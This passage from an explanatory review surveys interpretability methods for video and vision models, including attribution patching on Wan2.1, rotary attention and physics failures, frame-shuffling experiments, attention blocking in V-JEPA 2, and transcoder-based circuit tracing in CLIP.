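A map of pixels also leaves out other inputs, such as the position indices that tell a transformer where each token belongs in the sequence. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, tested whether models that answer questions about videos get the order of events from the pictures or from these indices. Rahman reversed the frames but kept each frame's original index, so the two sources conflicted.

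Qwen3-VL usually followed the pictures and gave the answer for the reversed event 2.4 times as often as chance. Molmo2 followed the indices, which still gave the original order. Shown a background changing from blue to pink, it answered that the colour changed from pink to blue, as in the original clip. When the indices matched the reversed order, Molmo2 described the reversed events correctly, so it can process backward clips. Both models gain about 20 percentage points from seeing a whole video instead of one frame. A heat map over the pixels couldn't show that Molmo2 gets the direction of events from the indices.

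### A score for an output without words

Attribution to components needs a single number to explain. In text, researchers often use the difference between two logits, such as "Bob" minus "Vanessa". If $x$ is the model's final vector and $u$ the vector for each word, the difference is

$$m = x^\top(u_\text{Bob} - u_\text{Vanessa})$$

This cancels anything that raises both words equally and leaves the choice between them.

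A video generator outputs a field of numbers, so there are no competing words to compare. The total squared change is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Changing 1,000 values by 0.1 gives a total of 10, and so does changing 10 values by 1, but the first might slightly darken the background while the second might move a small ball.

For a latent-prediction model, two possible futures could replace the two words. Suppose $z_A$ is the target encoder's vector for a clip in which a ball rolls on, $z_B$ is its vector for a clip in which the ball turns back, and $\hat{z}$ is the model's prediction. How much closer the prediction is to the first future is

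$$\lVert \hat{z} - z_B \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_A \rVert^2 = 2\,\hat{z}^\top(z_A - z_B) + \text{constant}$$

This has the same form as the logit difference, apart from the constant and the factor of 2. It requires that the two clips differ only in the event under study, as the matched pairs in IntPhys are designed to do.

### Attribution patching

With a measure chosen, a researcher could patch every component in turn, but each patch requires another run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $n$ be a component's activation in the normal run and $n'$ its replacement. The exact effect of the patch is

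$$c = m(n') - m(n)$$

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the first term by a straight line through the normal activation:

$$m(n') \approx m(n) + (n' - n)^\top \nabla_n m$$

Subtracting $m(n)$ gives the estimate

$$c \approx (n' - n)^\top \nabla_n m$$

One forward pass computes the activations of all the components, and one backward pass computes their gradients. The estimate resembles integrated gradients with one step instead of 50.

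The estimate fails when $m$ doesn't change linearly with $n$. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 as $n$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level, and a component has $n = 3$. Replacing $n$ with 0 lowers $m$ by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. This kind of error may partly explain why Wulff and Cangelosi's estimates matched actual patching on GR00T but not on π0.5.

### Which heads move the ball?

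Li and colleagues applied attribution patching to Wan2.1, a text-to-video diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their main prompt describes a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. Wan2.1 gets the prompt through cross-attention, in which video tokens draw information from the words. Each of its 30 layers has 12 cross-attention heads.

The attention from the video tokens to the word "basketball" shows when the model determines the ball's path. This attention looks random at the first of 50 denoising steps, covers several possible positions in a frame by step 3, and narrows to one by step 5. Li and colleagues therefore calculated scores for the first five steps. Patching each of 360 heads at each of these steps would take 1,800 runs, whereas attribution patching needs five forward and backward passes.

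At each step, the model outputs a velocity $u(p)$ for every position $p$, which tells the program how to move the noisy clip towards a clean one. The measure is

$$m = \sum_p M(p)\; u(p)^\top \big(u_\text{prompt}(p) - u_\text{no prompt}(p)\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 along the ball's path in the finished video and 0 elsewhere. The term in brackets comes from the normal run and stays fixed. It is the change in velocity that the prompt causes, so $m$ measures how much of the prompt's effect reaches the ball's path. Li and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all positions, so the head can still add its usual content but can't put it in a particular place.

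They compared the scores with how strongly each head attends to the ball's final path. They then set groups of heads to zero throughout generation and looked at the resulting videos.

| Attention on the ball's path | Attribution score | Effect of removing the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | The ball stops moving, but not if the heads in the first two layers are kept |
| Weak | High | Same shape and path |
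| Strong | High | The path collapses |
| Strong | Very low | Slightly different starting position, same path |

Neither measure identifies the important heads by itself. Some heads with high scores don't affect the path, probably because the measure includes everything the prompt adds to the ball's area, such as colour and texture. Other possible causes are the linear approximation and the difference between averaging a head's output at one step and setting it to zero at every step. Exact patching with the same measure would distinguish between these explanations.

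The removals do pass the intervention test for a small group of heads that have high scores and strong attention on the path. The groups behaved similarly with other random seeds and with a block sliding down a slope. However, the comparison lacks random groups matched for size and score, and people judged the changes in motion by eye.

### Attention between frames

Cross-attention brings in the word "basketball", but self-attention has to make the ball's positions in different frames fit together. Li and colleagues argue that this is where physics goes wrong. Wan2.1 uses rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. For two identical vectors a distance $\Delta p$ apart, one pair of coordinates contributes

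$$\lVert q \rVert^2 \cos(\theta\, \Delta p)$$

to their attention score, where $\theta$ is a fixed frequency. The contribution is largest at distance zero, so a patch tends to attend to the same place in other frames, even if the ball should be elsewhere.

In one failed video, the basketball stops in mid-air. At denoising step 2, a low position for the ball in frame 14 has the strongest support from the other frames. One step later, a higher position scores more, 0.33 against 0.21. By then the model has fixed the ball at a nearby position in frame 10, which seems to pull the ball in frame 14 towards it.

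To weaken this pull, Li and colleagues multiplied the spatial frequencies by a factor below 1 during the first five steps. With $\theta = 0.5$ and a distance of two patches, a factor of 0.75 raises the cosine from 0.54 to 0.73. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 prompts, the share of videos rated physically plausible rose from 29.5% to 39.9%. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but they searched for settings that worked, and such a search can find settings that help for other reasons.

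Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, measured how a video generator matches points between frames. They took the query vector at a point in the first frame, found the most similar key vector in each later frame, and compared the resulting path with one from a separate tracking program. In CogVideoX-2B, the 20 best combinations of layer and denoising step were all in one layer. Queries and keys gave more accurate matches than the activations after the attention layer, so examining only the residual stream would miss some of this information.

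The matching improves during denoising and declines slightly near the end. If CogVideoX sets paths as early as Wan2.1 does, the clearest matches appear after the path is set, and a layer that tracks well may be maintaining that path. Nam and colleagues disturbed the attention between frames in the layers that match best, then steered generation away from the degraded result, which made motion more consistent. This supports a causal role for those layers in keeping motion coherent, but not in determining where an object goes.

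### Shuffled frames as the corrupted run

Activation patching needs a corrupted input that differs from the clean one in only one respect. For questions about time, shuffling the frames is an obvious choice because it leaves each frame intact, but it helps only if the answer depends on their order. Rahman measured how many percentage points of accuracy the Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models lose on average when the frames are shuffled.

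| Type of question | Molmo2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| How something changes | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 5 | 1 |
| Which action occurs | 1 | 1 |

Speed questions need more than one frame, since both model families score 11 points higher with the full video than with a single frame. But shuffling the frames hardly affects the answers, so patching has almost nothing to reverse. A researcher studying speed would need a different corruption, such as playing the clip at half speed.

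Rahman saved the visual tokens' activations from the normal run and patched them into the shuffled run. Each frame received its own saved activations, wherever the shuffle had put it, while the words and position indices stayed the same. This tests whether restoring the visual tokens' normal activations can correct the answer.

The patch must suit the model's architecture. Qwen3-VL, for example, adds features from the image encoder inside each of the first three layers of its language model. Patching only the first layer lets shuffled features back in at the next two, so Rahman also patched all three. Rahman's probes could barely read the frame order at the language model's input, but it became readable across the middle layers.

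These models answer in words, so Rahman could score the patched runs by their answers. A latent-prediction model would need a measure like the one based on two futures. V-JEPA 2 also combines two frames in each token. Shuffling single frames would create pairs that never occur in the original clip, so there would be no matching activation to copy. Shuffling whole pairs would avoid this.

### Swapping layers and erasing steps

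Wang and colleagues patched entire layers in a task where the model must pick out an object on a blank background. They ran the generator on two arrangements of objects, then repeated one run using one layer's activations from the other run. They made this swap at the first denoising step, with ten further kinds of object and five random seeds. Swapping a single layer between about the 15th and the 35th made the model pick the other object.

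This is strong evidence that the first step already contains a decision about the object, but weaker evidence that the swapped layer makes that decision. If a swap replaces the activations of all tokens, the later layers work from the other run's information, so the choice can be expected to change. Swapping only the tokens that cover the objects would locate the information more precisely.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the model solves problems over the denoising steps rather than from frame to frame. When they replaced all frames with noise at one step, the puzzle score fell from 0.685 to below 0.3, much further than when they put noise in one frame at every step, which leaves the other frames intact. But replacing all frames also erases everything the model has produced so far and leaves fewer steps to rebuild it. The score would fall even if the denoising steps only cleaned up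 the picture.

Their other evidence comes from the clean video that the model predicts at each step,

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_s - \sigma_s\, v(x_s)$$

where $x_s$ is the noisy clip, $\sigma_s$ the noise level and $v$ the model's output. Because a decoder can turn $\hat{x}_0$ into pictures, this is one of the few ways to view an unfinished computation without training another tool. In 72% of 200 examples, early predictions showed several possible answers at once, such as two routes through a maze, and later steps left only one.

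Wang and colleagues interpret this as a search among candidates. A simpler explanation is that a network trained with squared error minimizes its error by predicting the average of the clean videos that fit its noisy input. Many videos fit early in denoising, so the average would show several routes overlaid whether or not the network compares them. The overlays are more common in the model tuned on puzzles than in general video generators, which may mean tuning narrows the average to sensible answers.

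### Blocking nearby attention in V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 has no denoising steps, so its layers can be tested in a single pass. Joseph and colleagues found that the layers where direction and plausibility become readable contain both long-range attention heads and some unusually local ones, which draw on patches close together in space and time. To test whether the local attention matters, they set attention to nearby tokens to zero in these layers and rescaled the remaining attention.

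Their clips have 8 time steps, each with a 14 by 14 grid of patches. In the table, "3 patches" means that a token can't attend to any position within 3 patches of its own, at any time step. "1 step" means that it can't attend to its own time step or the adjacent ones. Direction is an R², and the other two columns are accuracies.

| Blocked attention | Direction | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
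|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| 1 step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 6 steps | 0.80 | 50.8% | 25.6% |

Blocking 3 patches or 1 step alone hardly affects direction, but blocking both almost eliminates it, presumably because either route can supply the information. ImageNet accuracy, measured on still photographs, hardly changes, so the edit hasn't simply broken the network.

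However, the combined block is large. If it removes every token that is near in either space or time, a token in the middle of the clip can no longer attend to 733 of the 1,568 tokens, or 47%. ImageNet is also a weak control, because a video encoder presumably receives a photograph as a clip of identical frames, so distant time steps still contain the content of the blocked ones. Blocking an equal number of distant tokens, or the same nearby tokens in other layers, would show whether local attention at this depth is especially important. The February 2026 preprint reports neither comparison.

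Direction and plausibility both depend on attention in these layers, but apparently on different parts of it. In the table, blocking 3 patches and 1 step nearly eliminates direction, while plausibility stays well above the 50% expected by chance. Blocking 3 steps leaves plausibility near chance but direction at 0.83. These results give reason to doubt Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that the two properties depend on a shared mechanism.

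These experiments still measure the outcome by a probe's score, so they show what the network needs to make direction readable to the probe but don't establish what it needs to predict where the ball will go.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and layers are large components that may do several jobs. Circuit tracing works with features instead. It begins by replacing each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which computes

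$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_d z + b_d$$

Training compares the result with $\text{FF}(x)$, the feed-forward layer's own output:

$$L = \lVert \text{FF}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$$

In the graph that a researcher then builds for one input, the weight of each connection depends on the source feature's linear effect on the target. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, that effect is

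$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^\top\, J\, e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the direction that the source feature writes, $e_t$ is the direction that the target feature reads, and $J$ describes how the layers in between pass the signal on. To make $J$ linear, the program fixes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for this input. Whatever the transcoder misses, $\text{FF}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, enters the graph as an error node. The connections into a node then add up exactly, but credit that flows through an error node has no interpretation.

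The graphs in that study start from 256 image tokens inside the language model Gemma-3-4B. A separate encoder produces these tokens, and the graphs don't extend into it, so they can show that an image token activates a feature related to sea otters, but not how the encoder recognised the otter.

### Replacing the layers of a vision transformer

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested whether the method works inside an image encoder. They used CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with vectors for the names of possible classes. In their cross-layer version, features from one layer can help reconstruct the outputs of all later ones:

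$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i W^{i \to j}$$

The reconstructions were good, usually with an R² of about 0.9. Running CLIP with the transcoders in place was a harder test, because each transcoder's input included the errors of those before it. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for the version of CLIP with larger patches. Unedited, that version scores 80.4%. The summary token is an extra token from which CLIP takes its final image vector.

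| Layers replaced | Summary token only | All tokens | All tokens, ordinary transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 of 12 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Transcoders succeeded in the two least demanding cases, late layers and the summary token. When transcoders are applied only to the summary token, the original network still processes all the patches. In the last layer, the feed-forward output for the patches can't affect the classification, because no later attention layer passes it to the summary token. V-JEPA 2 outputs a vector for every patch and its predictor uses those vectors, so the all-tokens column is the better guide to how transcoders would perform on that model.

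The drop can be smaller than 11 percentage points, depending on the type of transcoder. The score for the version of CLIP with smaller patches fell only from 84.3% to 83.1% with one type, but to 70.8% with another. Video researchers would therefore have to test several transcoder designs before trusting a graph.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also scored how much each earlier layer contributes to the reconstruction of the last one. On the 100 ImageNet classes, removing the layer with the highest score lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers left it unchanged. When the top layer was removed on COCO, another image dataset, the drop was only 0.3 points. The scores seem to identify important layers on ImageNet, but removing a random layer would have been a useful control.

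### Circuits for abstract ideas

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces features from the image to the output to find out how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract ideas, such as "angry", in simple icons. The researchers suspected that the models use concrete signs, such as fire.

The method works backwards from the output and divides the credit at each node among its incoming connections in proportion to their strength. If "angry" gets 0.6 from a fire feature and 0.2 from a face feature, the fire feature receives 75% of the credit and the face feature 25%. The method discards negative connections, so the circuit omits features that counted against the answer.

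In CLIP, features for colours and shapes dominate the early layers, and the share of features for objects, written text and abstract ideas grows with depth. CLIP processes icons that mainly spell out a word through a separate route, from shape features to text features.

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features that carried the most credit. In CLIP, adding noise to features that held half of the credit could make the correct answer more than seven times less likely, while equal noise in random features had almost no effect. They also tried rebuilding the output from the circuit alone. Adding the 3–4% most active features outside the circuit nearly restored the original score, but a random circuit of the same size failed even with all the outside features restored. The intervention evidence for these circuits is stronger than for most results on video.

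The names of the features are less certain. A language model listed what each icon shows, and features could only be given names from that icon's list. A feature that responds to both red and circles is therefore called "red" whenever the icon contains no circle, which makes the names look more precise than the features are. The transcoders also keep 1,024 features active, compared with 48 in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the description uses more numbers than the activation itself.

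### What a graph of a video model would need

All three transcoder studies use still images, and none provides an attribution graph of a video or latent-prediction model. Ding and colleagues caution that their circuits may not fully capture how models process photographs or videos. They also average each feature over the patches of an image. Doing this with video would discard an object's position, and averaging over time as well would discard its movement.

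The size of the graph is an obvious obstacle. At 48 active features per token in each layer, a 20-word sentence in a 34-layer language model produces about 33,000 active features. A 16-frame clip in the smallest V-JEPA 2 model that Joseph and colleagues tested, with 1,568 tokens and 24 layers, produces 1.8 million. Wan2.1, with 32,760 tokens and 30 layers, produces 47 million at each of its 50 denoising steps. To make the graph readable, researchers would have to group each object's features across patches and frames.

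A more basic problem is that the standard graph holds attention fixed, so it shows what information attention carried but not why attention went to one place instead of another. If Li and colleagues are right, the basketball stops in mid-air because attention favours the wrong position, and the graph would not show that cause.

DreamerV3, with its one compact state per time step, avoids some of these difficulties, and its predicted reward is a single number that attribution can explain directly. To find the source of a remembered fact, a researcher can follow the gradient back through the recurrent states:

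$$\frac{\partial r_T}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial r_T}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $r_T$ is the predicted reward at step $T$ and $h_t$ is the earlier state, with the actions and latent codes held fixed. The product can shrink towards zero or grow very large over many steps, so a small gradient doesn't prove that the model no longer retains the fact. Patching the earlier state and running the model forward again would test this directly.
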